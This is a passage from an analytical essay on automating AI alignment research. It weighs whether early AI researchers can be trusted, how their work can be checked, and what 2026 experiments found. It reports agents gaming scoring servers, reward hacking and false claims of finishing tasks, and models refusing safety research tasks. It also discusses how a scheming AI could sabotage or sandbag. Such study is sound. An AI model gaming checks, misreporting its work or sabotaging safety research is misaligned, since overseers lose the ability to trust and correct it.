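By late 2026 the leading systems had much of the research skill. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised it and approved the results. But Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed in four to eight hours still needed human help along the way, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed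 over. Both companies measured their own systems, and neither company's figures cover alignment research alone.

Showing that Agent 0 is not scheming is much harder. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish the models that companies use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The last step of OpenAI's 2023 plan was a test of this kind, meant to show that the team's methods would catch a deliberately misaligned model. Methods that examine a model's internal workings may do better, but a laboratory that relied only on standard behavioural tests would have little basis for calling its first system safe.

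Agent 0 faces a similar problem when it helps judge Agent 1, because Agent 1 may be slightly better at hiding things than Agent 0 is at finding them. People can give Agent 0 advantages, such as many copies, plenty of time, and access to Agent 1's training records and internal workings. These advantages help most when the gap in ability is small.

Leike thought the bar for an alignment MVP was fairly modest. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because AI can work faster and try many things in parallel. Recognising a good idea is also often easier than coming up with one. He imagined picking the best of a hundred, or a million, alignment ideas from a future model.

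Whether a million ideas would help depends on how accurately people can choose between them. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and reviewers accept every good idea but also one bad idea in every hundred. From a million ideas they would accept 1,000 good ones and almost 10,000 bad ones. More ideas would not improve that ratio, but better reviewing would. Leike's answer to this concern was that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will not adopt good proposals from other people either. But Carlsmith points out that people also judge a proposal by where it came from. They often have good reason to believe a colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, and such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

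Leike also said that an alignment MVP would not need access to the open internet or the outside world. This removes some dangers, but the bootstrapping plan gives the system more sensitive access, to the training and testing of its successor. The system can influence what the successor becomes without ever connecting to the internet, so a laboratory would have to monitor this access at least as closely as network access.

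Leike also did not think the system had to be fully aligned. It could withhold some of what it knew as long as it sometimes said something useful. This is reasonable when the AI suggests ideas and people decide which ones to use, because researchers who get ten good ideas are better off even if the AI withholds ten more. Withholding is much worse when the AI is assessing its successor, because it might withhold evidence that the successor is scheming. The AI therefore has to be more aligned as it takes on more of the work, and Leike's lower standard applies mainly to the early stage of the plan.

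Carlsmith sets a higher bar for skill, since his alignment MVP has to do every kind of thinking that alignment research involves at least as well as the top human experts. Some critics argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence will need to understand it as thoroughly as engineers understand a rocket. Carlsmith agrees that building one safely probably requires deep understanding, but thinks people may not need that understanding themselves, because later AI systems may do the building. People may not have to make much progress in ethics first either, just as they can automate physics without first making much progress in physics.

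Critics also say that nobody can safely run the most important experiment, which is to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see what it does. Carlsmith replies that people often predict behaviour they have never tested. Before he hands a knife to someone he knows well, he can be confident that the person will not stab him. The comparison works best for a system that resembles familiar ones and is not trying to mislead people. An alignment MVP is a better candidate for this kind of prediction than a superintelligence, because it is less powerful and much less likely to need a chance to take over to do its work.

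### Whether an alignment MVP is an easier target than aligned superintelligence

Carlsmith argues that people should aim for an alignment MVP, an aligned system that can do alignment research at least as well as the best experts, even if they could align a superintelligence by themselves. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, but weaker systems probably could too, and he assumes that they are no harder to align. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence alone could also do it with an MVP's help. People might also be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence without one.

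The argument is valid, but it addresses only the plan's difficulty and leaves out its danger. Given enough time, researchers working without AI help could learn how to align powerful systems before building any. On the MVP path, they must build a system as good as the best human researchers while the larger problem is still unsolved. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum post, argues that such a system would itself be a form of AGI, with similar risks. In that case, the plan would work only if this system were easier to align than AGI in general. The single goal of solving alignment may be easier to instil than more open-ended goals, but the post treats this as an open question.

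Carlsmith doubts that almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in safely automating expert-level alignment research, in which case the MVP path would save little effort. He expects superintelligence to bring distinctive problems, which make an alignment MVP look easier by comparison but also leave it with more to solve. He admits that even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, though automated research could still help by producing evidence of the danger.

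The argument also assumes that people can tell when they have an alignment MVP. Carlsmith's definition requires the system to do its research safely, so a laboratory that mistakes a schemer for an alignment MVP gets none of the benefits he describes and may be worse off than with human researchers alone. He acknowledges that, with extreme restraint in AI development, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the most trusted workers, who would probably be human for some time. Even then, he thinks those people might do better to aim for an alignment MVP than directly for a safe superintelligence.

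An alignment MVP that is only faster than people would save time, but it would not solve a problem that the best people could never solve. The time saved could still be very valuable. Clymer suggests that AI researchers working ten times as fast as people could do about five years of human work in six months. Carlsmith notes that the argument that people might need an alignment MVP to succeed at all is strongest if the MVP is at least somewhat better than the best humans.

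Carlsmith also expects AI capable of this work to exist in time, because he thinks an AI able to take control from people could probably do alignment research at the level of top experts. Such an AI would eventually need that skill if it wanted more capable successors to share its goals. So for at least some period before a loss of control, some developer would probably have AI with the necessary skill, and would have to get it to use that skill safely. The argument does not establish how long that period would last, or whether the AI would already be dangerous by then.

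Critics sometimes mock the plan as getting AI to "do our alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that the word "homework" implies that people have a duty to do this work themselves and are shirking it. Few people make the same complaint when AI writes code or helps with cancer research. That is a good answer to the charge of laziness, but a pupil who cannot do the exercise also cannot tell whether a copied answer is right. Bugs in AI-written code often make the program fail, and someone fixes them, but people may not get a second chance if an AI's argument that its successor is safe has a serious flaw, as Carlsmith says when he compares alignment with other research.

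He suspects that many critics object to relying on insufficiently aligned AI rather than to AI help as such, since the older seed AI picture relied on AI help too. On his reading, they think human researchers must make much more progress before any system is fit to take over the work, so the two sides mainly disagree about how good Agent 0 has to be and how much human work it will take to get there.

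Leike identified another danger in his own plan. Because alignment experiments overlap so heavily with capabilities work, a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. By the time the system contributed significantly to alignment, it might already be automating capabilities research. He thought this automation would very likely happen anyway, because its timing depended mostly on the models' abilities. If so, work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall speed of AI progress.

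This was a reasonable view for a small alignment team in 2022. It fits less well with what Pachocki says about OpenAI in 2026, since a company that can choose whether to improve its models at mathematics or at AI research has some control over which abilities arrive first. The company also has to decide how to use its AI researchers. Suppose that people would need five years to learn how to align Agent 1, and that copies of Agent 0 can do it in six months. If other copies of Agent 0 have Agent 1 ready in three months, the company must either wait three more months or deploy Agent 1 with the alignment work half finished.

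## Must the first systems be trusted, or is it enough to check their work?

A laboratory following the capability-band plan hopes to use its systems' work without knowing whether they mean well, while one following the bootstrapping plan first wants to establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Whether it is enough to check a piece of work depends mostly on how well people can judge it.

### Judging the work and judging its source

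Carlsmith uses the example of checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. One way is to read it and try to understand its claims. He calls this output-focused evaluation because it examines the finished product. Someone who finds the mathematics too hard can ask what other physicists think of the professors who wrote the book, and whether experts reviewed it. This is process-focused evaluation, because it examines how the book came about.

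Most real judgements combine checking the work with trusting its source. A detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent is also assuming that an ordinary man could not invent so much detail without contradicting himself. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, a code review that catches every honest mistake is enough only if the manager has reason to think the programmer is not hiding anything.

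For a few tasks, it hardly matters whether the system is trustworthy. If it claims that 3,233 is 53 times 61, anyone can do the multiplication, so a dishonest system gains nothing by lying. But a reader who finds no flaw in a long argument that a new model is safe may have missed one, and has to rely on what they know about the system that wrote it.

When the author is an AI, people can get process evidence in two main ways. The first is to study its behaviour. For example, if staff can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about how it will do on level 3. The second is to look for signs of what the model is trying to do, in its internal workings or its written reasoning. If people could see that the model was doing its best, and also thought it was competent, they would have good reason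 to rely on work they could not judge.

A scheming system can make the behavioural evidence misleading by working honestly on levels 1 and 2, where it knows people can check the answers, and cheating on level 3. So people who cannot judge the work itself need process evidence most, but they have to rule out scheming before they can rely on that evidence.

### What people can check without trusting the system

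Carlsmith calls alignment research with a measurable target "number go up" work. For example, a laboratory might ask an AI to find a training method that makes a model less likely to falsely claim it has finished a task. Staff can keep the test tasks secret, run the new model on them and count the false claims. An untrusted system could do this job, since the staff do the counting. They still have to judge whether a lower count means that the model has become more honest, because the count alone can't establish that.

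Work that Carlsmith calls normal science has no single target, but people can test its claims. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated situations. If an untrusted AI reported a result like this, other researchers could repeat the training, change the type of code and see whether the effect still appeared. If the AI also offered an explanation, they could derive further predictions from it and test them.

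Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at judging normal science because they can check it with both experiments and mathematics. Fields that lack one of these have more trouble. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists find it harder to settle disputes over theories that make no testable predictions. Alignment researchers can usually run another experiment, often with much less computing power than a capabilities experiment needs. That advantage could disappear if scheming turned out to start in the early stage of training, which uses the most computing power, because researchers would then have to repeat that stage many times.

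Proofs are also easy to check without trusting the system that wrote them, although a flawed proof can look correct at first. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post about convincing but wrong AI work, reports that when its author asked models for new mathematical proofs, the newer models' proofs looked better and the holes in them took longer to find. But the author could always ask for a version that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model could not supply one. Computer-checked proofs would help less with alignment. Much formal alignment research tries to capture an informal idea, such as what it means to be an agent, in exact mathematics, and Carlsmith points out that no proof can show whether the mathematics has captured the idea.

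That question belongs to conceptual research, as does any argument that a training method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. An untrusted system can help by suggesting arguments and objections, which people may find useful whatever its motives. But staff who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one should not act on the system's conclusion.

People may be able to judge more than this with AI's help. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Leike (2023) starts from the claim that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a customer can choose a good phone without knowing how to build one. He admits there are exceptions, especially in cryptography, but thinks the claim holds for alignment research.

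Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level 1 tasks reliably by themselves, but to judge level 2 tasks reliably they need help from an assistant that has learned only level 1 tasks. For example, a person may be unable to find the bugs in a large program, but if an assistant points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, the person can run the program to check. Alignment research that people could judge in this way would be free of any flaw they could confirm once it was pointed out.

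Checking would cover a great deal. A reviewer can confirm that an experiment used the same data for training and testing, or that a result disappears when someone repeats the run. It is much harder to confirm a complaint such as "this experiment tells us nothing about a more capable system", because experts may disagree even after they understand it. From level 3 upwards, the assistant also does work that people cannot judge directly. Leike worries that a model may know better than its trainers which level a task belongs to, and behave badly on the tasks that nobody at that stage can check. In 2023 he did not know how to solve this.

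### Using experiments to improve the checking

Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first, since it is easier to check, and then using the automated researchers to improve how people check conceptual work. He assumes that the path to a safe superintelligence needs conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, in which case experimental work could be most of what they need to build it.

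Many of these experiments would compare ways of helping people judge. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then give the AI to physicists who are not string theorists and see whether they can use it to reach the same results. They could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and record how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the true one. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and see whether reviewers catch more of the mistakes with AI help.

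Leike describes how to run the last kind of test as a randomised trial. Researchers take a real answer from an AI and make a second version with a flaw in it. Each reviewer sees only one version, and some reviewers have AI help. Because the researchers know what the flaws are, they can tell that the help works if reviewers who have it find more of them. In an earlier experiment by Leike and his colleagues, people who read AI-written criticisms of a summary found more flaws in it, though the effect was fairly small. A member of his audience pointed out that, in such a trial, an assistant might detect that someone has altered the text without recognising what is wrong with it, and so seem more useful than it would be with an AI's natural mistakes.

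Automated researchers could also study the AIs themselves. They could test a model in a very wide range of situations, look for patterns, and check whether those patterns predict its behaviour in new situations. They could do far more of the slow work of tracing what happens inside a model. This would strengthen the process evidence, which people need most when they cannot judge the work.

Checking has limits. Carlsmith himself doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge a new string theory paper, even if they split it into small pieces and listened to AIs debate each one. But he argues that the first systems only need to match the best human experts, so the people judging them would be reviewing something like a colleague's work. He also concedes that experiments are harder to run on the subjects closest to conceptual alignment research, because those subjects have fewer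 agreed answers. Analytic philosophers often agree about whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, so researchers could start with those judgments.

All these experiments need questions whose answers somebody already knows, so the proposal depends on a method that works on those questions also working on questions without known answers. If AI help lets non-specialists judge string theory, philosophy and mathematics, that would be encouraging evidence that it will help them judge a safety argument. But the researchers would still be extrapolating, and a mistake about the safety argument would do the most harm.

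### Why people may miss the errors that matter

Bowkis and colleagues think this gap is larger than supporters of automated alignment assume, even if Agent 0 is not scheming. Using Leike's distinction, they place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them but may still be easy to judge. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it one. They call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Repeating a review or adding reviewers can average out random errors, but not a mistake that everyone tends to make.

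They count the overall safety assessment as this kind of task. The laboratory cannot safely give Agent 1 a real opportunity to do harm, so it must rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside Agent 1. Suppose Agent 1 gives honest answers in 990 tests out of 1,000. Counting the answers is a crisp task, but there is no answer key for judging what they imply about Agent 1 in a situation where lying would give it control of the laboratory. Somebody also has to combine this evidence with many other results that may share the same hidden assumptions, and choose which lines of research deserve more effort.

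Training an AI on reviewers' verdicts about its research can make its errors harder to see. Suppose its reports contain 100 careless mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the careless mistakes and 10 of the subtle ones, missing 100 in total. After training, the AI makes only 10 careless mistakes but still makes 100 subtle ones. The reviewers now catch 9 careless mistakes and 10 subtle ones. The number they catch has fallen from 100 to 19, so the AI appears much better, but the number they miss has fallen only from 100 to 91. Training might even add subtle mistakes, if they help a report win approval.

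People also review human research, and human researchers want approval too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because training optimises it more strongly for approval, and because its mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an AI researcher testing a model for scheming might store the test in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer looking for the usual mistakes might not think to check the file name. Some leaks could be almost invisible, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people do not notice. Later, an AI may support its conclusions with concepts that people do not have, or with patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Its argument could be right, but if it contained an error, people would have no way to find it.

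The 45% and 29% rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite for impossible coding tasks match the companies' system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 45% when the prompt does not mention cheating and 12.5% when it tells the model not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 37.5% without the instruction and 20% with it for that model, and 45% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per model, so the difference between 45% and 37.5% may be only three attempts.

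The 29% rate of false claims to have finished a task comes from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI reports that the rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. In Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 did not deceive anyone. So newer models do not reliably cheat less, but a clear instruction can help a lot. None of these figures measures the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. The testers knew that any claim of success was false because they had designed the tasks that way, but a laboratory will not know in advance whether an AI is right when it says that Agent 1 is safe.

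In most sciences, later work exposes errors that reviewers miss. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could be wrong for decades without much harm, but if a laboratory is wrong about Agent 1, it may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that AI researchers need to perform these tasks well the first time.

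The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument, which *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes and develops. He thinks the most likely cause of disaster is slop, meaning plausible but low-quality AI work, rather than scheming. In his scenario, a laboratory uses an early AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces a solution that looks fine but that the staff cannot test. They believe they have solved the problem and build the more powerful system.

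One reader replied that an AI this sloppy would also have bad ideas for improving AI, so progress in capabilities should stall too. The author answered that developers can quickly test whether an idea makes a model better now, and discard it if it doesn't, but they can't quickly test whether it will cause trouble several generations later. This is a good answer for ideas with immediate effects, and it explains how a laboratory could move quickly towards a dangerous system with AI that is not good enough to make that system safe.

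Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI for hard-to-supervise tasks, and find a serious gap in each. Developers could train an AI on a related task that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it learns to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could instead use scalable oversight to break the task into easier pieces. Some of the pieces would still need fuzzy judgements, such as how much we can learn about Agent 1 from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Splitting the task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows whether that is true of safety assessments.

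The two sides disagree more about how hopeful to be than about what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can judge and beginners cannot, and on research completed after a model's training data ended. These are much the same experiments that Carlsmith wants automated researchers to run in large numbers. If the experiments go badly, his proposal is in trouble, but the laboratory would find out before it relied on the methods.

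### The dispute that people have not settled

Yudkowsky argues that people have already failed an easier version of this test. He says people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk, have argued for about ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano on alignment. He considers both of them honest. If people cannot work out which of two honest humans is right, he sees no reason to think they can judge the alignment arguments of AIs that think in unfamiliar ways and may be lying.

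Carlsmith treats the disagreement as a reason for pessimism about judging conceptual work. His best reply is that such work makes up only part of alignment research. Researchers who disagree about the fate of humanity can still agree on whether a method found a hidden goal planted in a model. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, because people can see whether its results are good.

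Carlsmith also separates judging who is right from judging whose work is good. Building an alignment MVP requires getting AI to produce research as good as that of the best human experts. People can often recognise expert work in philosophy without agreeing on the answers, and a great deal of such work might settle some of the questions. But if the dispute would persist after far more human research, some decision-makers could also stay wrong after far more AI research, so even a successful alignment MVP might not be enough.

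Researchers could test some parts of the dispute. If one side thinks that training against bad behaviour usually hides it, and the other thinks that it often removes it, they can train many models this way and check the results. But an important part of the disagreement is about how a system would behave once it was powerful enough to take over, and experiments on weaker systems can give only indirect evidence about that. The reply therefore works well for the research leading up to a safety assessment, but less well for the last step, deciding whether the evidence from weaker systems still applies.

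### Sabotage, sandbagging and what to do about scheming

The errors discussed so far come from AIs that want approval or make mistakes. A schemer would also choose when and where to be wrong. Researchers can set a trap for an AI that wants a high score by giving it a test in which revealing its willingness to cheat would raise its score. Carlsmith points out that a saboteur could recognise the trap and give up the points, because it wants its work to pass inspection for months or years. It could also help honestly with capabilities research and sabotage only the safety work. People who saw the good work would then trust it more than they should.

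Scientists have little practice at catching sabotage. Peer reviewers usually assume that an author may be careless or biased, but rarely that the author is trying to ruin the whole field. Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have led physics in the wrong direction if he had wanted to and the other physicists had been watching for it. He asks the same about a team of Einsteins, or a team of somewhat smarter ones, and whether a group of brilliant biologists could falsely convince their field that they had cured cancer. He does not claim to know, but he thinks experiments and mathematics leave a saboteur much less room than verbal argument does. Doctors would discover a false cure by giving it to patients, but a false argument that Agent 1 is safe would be exposed only when Agent 1 did harm.

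Sandbagging is a different problem, because reviewing the finished work cannot reveal it. A schemer could hand in twenty honest but mediocre experiments, all of which would pass inspection, and withhold the idea that would have exposed it. To catch sandbagging, people need some sense of what the model could have done. They might get that from its performance on other tasks or from training it harder on tasks they can check. Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether an AI can get away with sandbagging on checkable tasks.

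OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 shows how difficult this is to measure. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on one test, and it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be a test, and sometimes it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. In comparison runs without a reason to hold back, the figure was 0%. The model may not be inclined to sandbag, or it may have done well because it suspected a test. Apollo also tested how well the model could sabotage work, and the model beat the human results on every hard task for which Apollo had them.

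Open refusal is much easier to handle. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6. A laboratory loses time when a model refuses, but it can see the refusal and give the task to another model or a person.

Carlsmith describes three ways to get safe alignment research even though some AI systems might scheme. Scheming may not arise in the first systems that can do the work, especially if developers build them with methods like today's. If it does arise, people may be able to detect and prevent it with help from AIs that fall short of an alignment MVP. If they can't, they may still be able to get research from a schemer under strict checks and limits, but he wants any laboratory that tries this to do so only temporarily, mainly to produce research that lets people rule out scheming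 in later systems.

A laboratory could vary its approach by task. It might give experiments to a system that it only partly trusts, give short, narrow jobs to a system with no long-term goals, and ask for conceptual work only from a system that has passed every test for scheming. This makes more sense than one rule for every task, but it relies on staff sorting the tasks correctly. An experiment that looks easy to check may involve a judgement that a scheming system could exploit, such as which strange results to leave out.

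### Does serious science require a schemer?

The first of these routes is unavailable if critics are right that any AI able to do science as well as the best people would scheme by default. One version of the argument is that good science requires a planner that understands its own situation and has long-term goals, and such planners tend to scheme. Nate Soares, another critic, puts more weight on reflection. Some kinds of research require people to keep asking what they are really trying to achieve and why, and someone who asks this seriously may discover that they care about something different from what they assumed. An AI that did the same might decide that its real aims were not the ones its developers intended.

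This would explain why an AI could behave well for years and then change. But some scientists may do excellent work without questioning their deepest aims, and an AI that did question its aims might not end up wanting power. Even some sceptics of automated alignment, including Wentworth, accept that the first really useful AIs may not be schemers.

The claim should also be testable, because it implies that there is some kind of science that non-scheming AIs cannot do. The evidence so far, though weak, does not support the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports better scientific reasoning than in the previous model and no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low. According to the summary of results for Mythos Preview, the model sometimes invented input data or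 cited sources it had not consulted, but testers found no sign of unexpected, coherent goals.

These are developers' judgements about their own products, and they depend partly on tests that a scheming model would try to pass. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also showed that a model can do alarming things without a plan to take over. The strongest version of the critics' claim is about work that laboratories have not yet handed over in large amounts. Soares's argument concerns research in which the AI keeps asking what the project is for, while OpenAI's researchers still delegate very little high-level planning. So present systems may show that AI can run many experiments without scheming, but not yet that it can direct a research field without doing so.

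For the band laboratory, the claim would be a problem only for the most demanding tasks, and a schemer might do some of those if people could check the work well enough. The claim would nearly rule out the bootstrapping laboratory's plan, because Agent 0 has to be free of scheming while taking on more and more of the thinking, and if the critics are right it could not do both for long.

### What each plan needs from the first systems

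Where people can check the work properly, a laboratory following the capability band plan does not need to know what its systems want. It can accept a training method that passes hidden tests, an explanation that survives new experiments or a proof that a computer has verified. It still has to limit what the systems can do, look for sandbagging and make its checks good enough to catch a system that may be trying to sabotage the work. These requirements are demanding, but staff can work on them without first learning how to read an AI's motives.

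However, sandbagging threatens the band laboratory's most basic measurement. To place a model inside the band, staff must find out what harm it could do under its limits. A schemer has a good reason to do badly on that test, so that staff loosen the limits or give it more dangerous work. If staff can check success on the tasks they use to measure dangerous abilities, they may be able to train the model to show what it can do. Otherwise, they need some evidence about its honesty, or they must assume that it is considerably more capable than it appears.

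The bootstrapping laboratory can also rely on checking at first, while people still assemble the safety assessment and much of Agent 0's work is code and experiments that they can rerun. Carlsmith compares the safety case for a first alignment MVP with those for aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers must also combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. He hopes that people can make the judgement about the MVP without much help from AI. If they can, they need to trust Agent 0 less than the plan first suggests.

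People need to trust the agents more once the agents start making the judgements themselves, and ruling out scheming is then not enough. An Agent 1 that sincerely wants Agent 2 to be safe may still have learned in training to write assessments that convince people even when they are wrong, and it may believe them itself. The laboratory would have to trust Agent 1's judgement as well as its motives, and it cannot test that judgement by waiting to see whether Agent 2 causes a catastrophe.

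The band laboratory can put this off by leaving such judgements to people. It can use its systems for security, forecasting and experiments, and decline to build anything stronger until its staff are satisfied. But if it eventually wants to build a system above the band, someone must decide whether that system is safe. If its staff cannot decide this alone, they too will need an AI whose motives and judgement they can trust.

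## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have found

In 2026, several teams gave AI agents real research problems and scored the results. In most of these experiments, the agents did work that a laboratory might assign to its first systems under either plan. In one, a model helped align a slightly more capable model, which is the step the bootstrapping plan repeats.

### Weak teachers and strong students

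Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the problem people will face when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. A weak AI model labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels and see whether it copies the mistakes or outperforms the weak model. If stronger models reliably do better than the weak models that supervise them, people may be able to train a very capable system using their own imperfect judgements.

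Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when researchers train it on correct labels. If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 85%, then the student has recovered 25 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling and scores 0.83. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure is a share of the gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. A student that gets 62.5% when the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 63% also scores 0.83.

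In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small open models whose task was to pick which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each agent had an isolated workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and a store of shared code. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test. They sent their students' predictions to a separate server, which returned only a score.

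Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people were adjusting existing ones, and because the two people worked only about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days. But a gap this large is hard to explain by effort alone.

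Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. When Wen and colleagues left out these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic says the agents still scored almost three times as high as the people. A laboratory running many copies of one model therefore has to work to keep their research varied.

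Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding tasks to see whether they would work elsewhere. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human result was about half as high. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's training system, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the range of random variation. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had scored 0.78, well below the best method's score. The method estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels by comparing it with the strong model's own prediction. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting these predictions from Sonnet 4 was too crude.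 There is no evidence yet that any of the agents' ideas works on large models, though a single trial of one method does not show that they fail.

The agents could also use a server that held the right answers to check whether a new method was working, an advantage that people will lack when they supervise a superintelligence. A laboratory could use such a method on a superintelligence only if the method still worked where nobody has the answers. Anthropic hopes to use improved methods of this kind to train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project. It also says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation.

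### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found many ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, where the student had to say whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program. Others changed their answer to a single question to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Some trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance.

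Wen and colleagues say that none of them predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder questions of the same type did not reliably expose the tricks, because those questions often had the same flaws. The researchers therefore recommend trying every method on completely new datasets.

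These results support using untrusted systems where people control a strong check, as the capability-band plan proposes, because the agents produced methods that worked on new data even though they cheated. However, the check's designers did not foresee how the agents would get around it. These agents were only trying to get a high score, and a scheming system would be harder to catch.

### Ten alignment failures with public tests

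In August 2026, Chen and colleagues moved from this stand-in problem to alignment failures themselves. They picked ten that already had public tests, or benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a text the model is reading). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small open model for about half an hour, got a score, and then tried again.

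The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, but not the questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A method that raises a model's score on a benchmark from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the three gaps, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents had to reduce the failure in every form the benchmarks measured.

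In a separate run, a team of agents tried to improve results on a single prompt injection test, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests the team had never seen, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also made large gains, but almost none of those gains carried over to other tests.

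The results held up much better with several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden for each failure, and the agents' leading method beat the original model on all ten. It also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI talks to the model, tries to draw out bad behaviour and rates the results. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

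The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The best one for sycophancy closed about a quarter of the gap on the benchmarks. For deception, the audit score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the agents' rankings did just as well, so the agents' later gains on the benchmarks may not have made the model more honest, although Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to be sure.

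In another run, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in a larger open model. Their highest-scoring submission got 48 points, but Chen and colleagues rejected it, and the best one they accepted got 21.6. The rejected model looked safer in the audit but also refused more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check to rule out such models. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed it.

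### The comparison with human researchers

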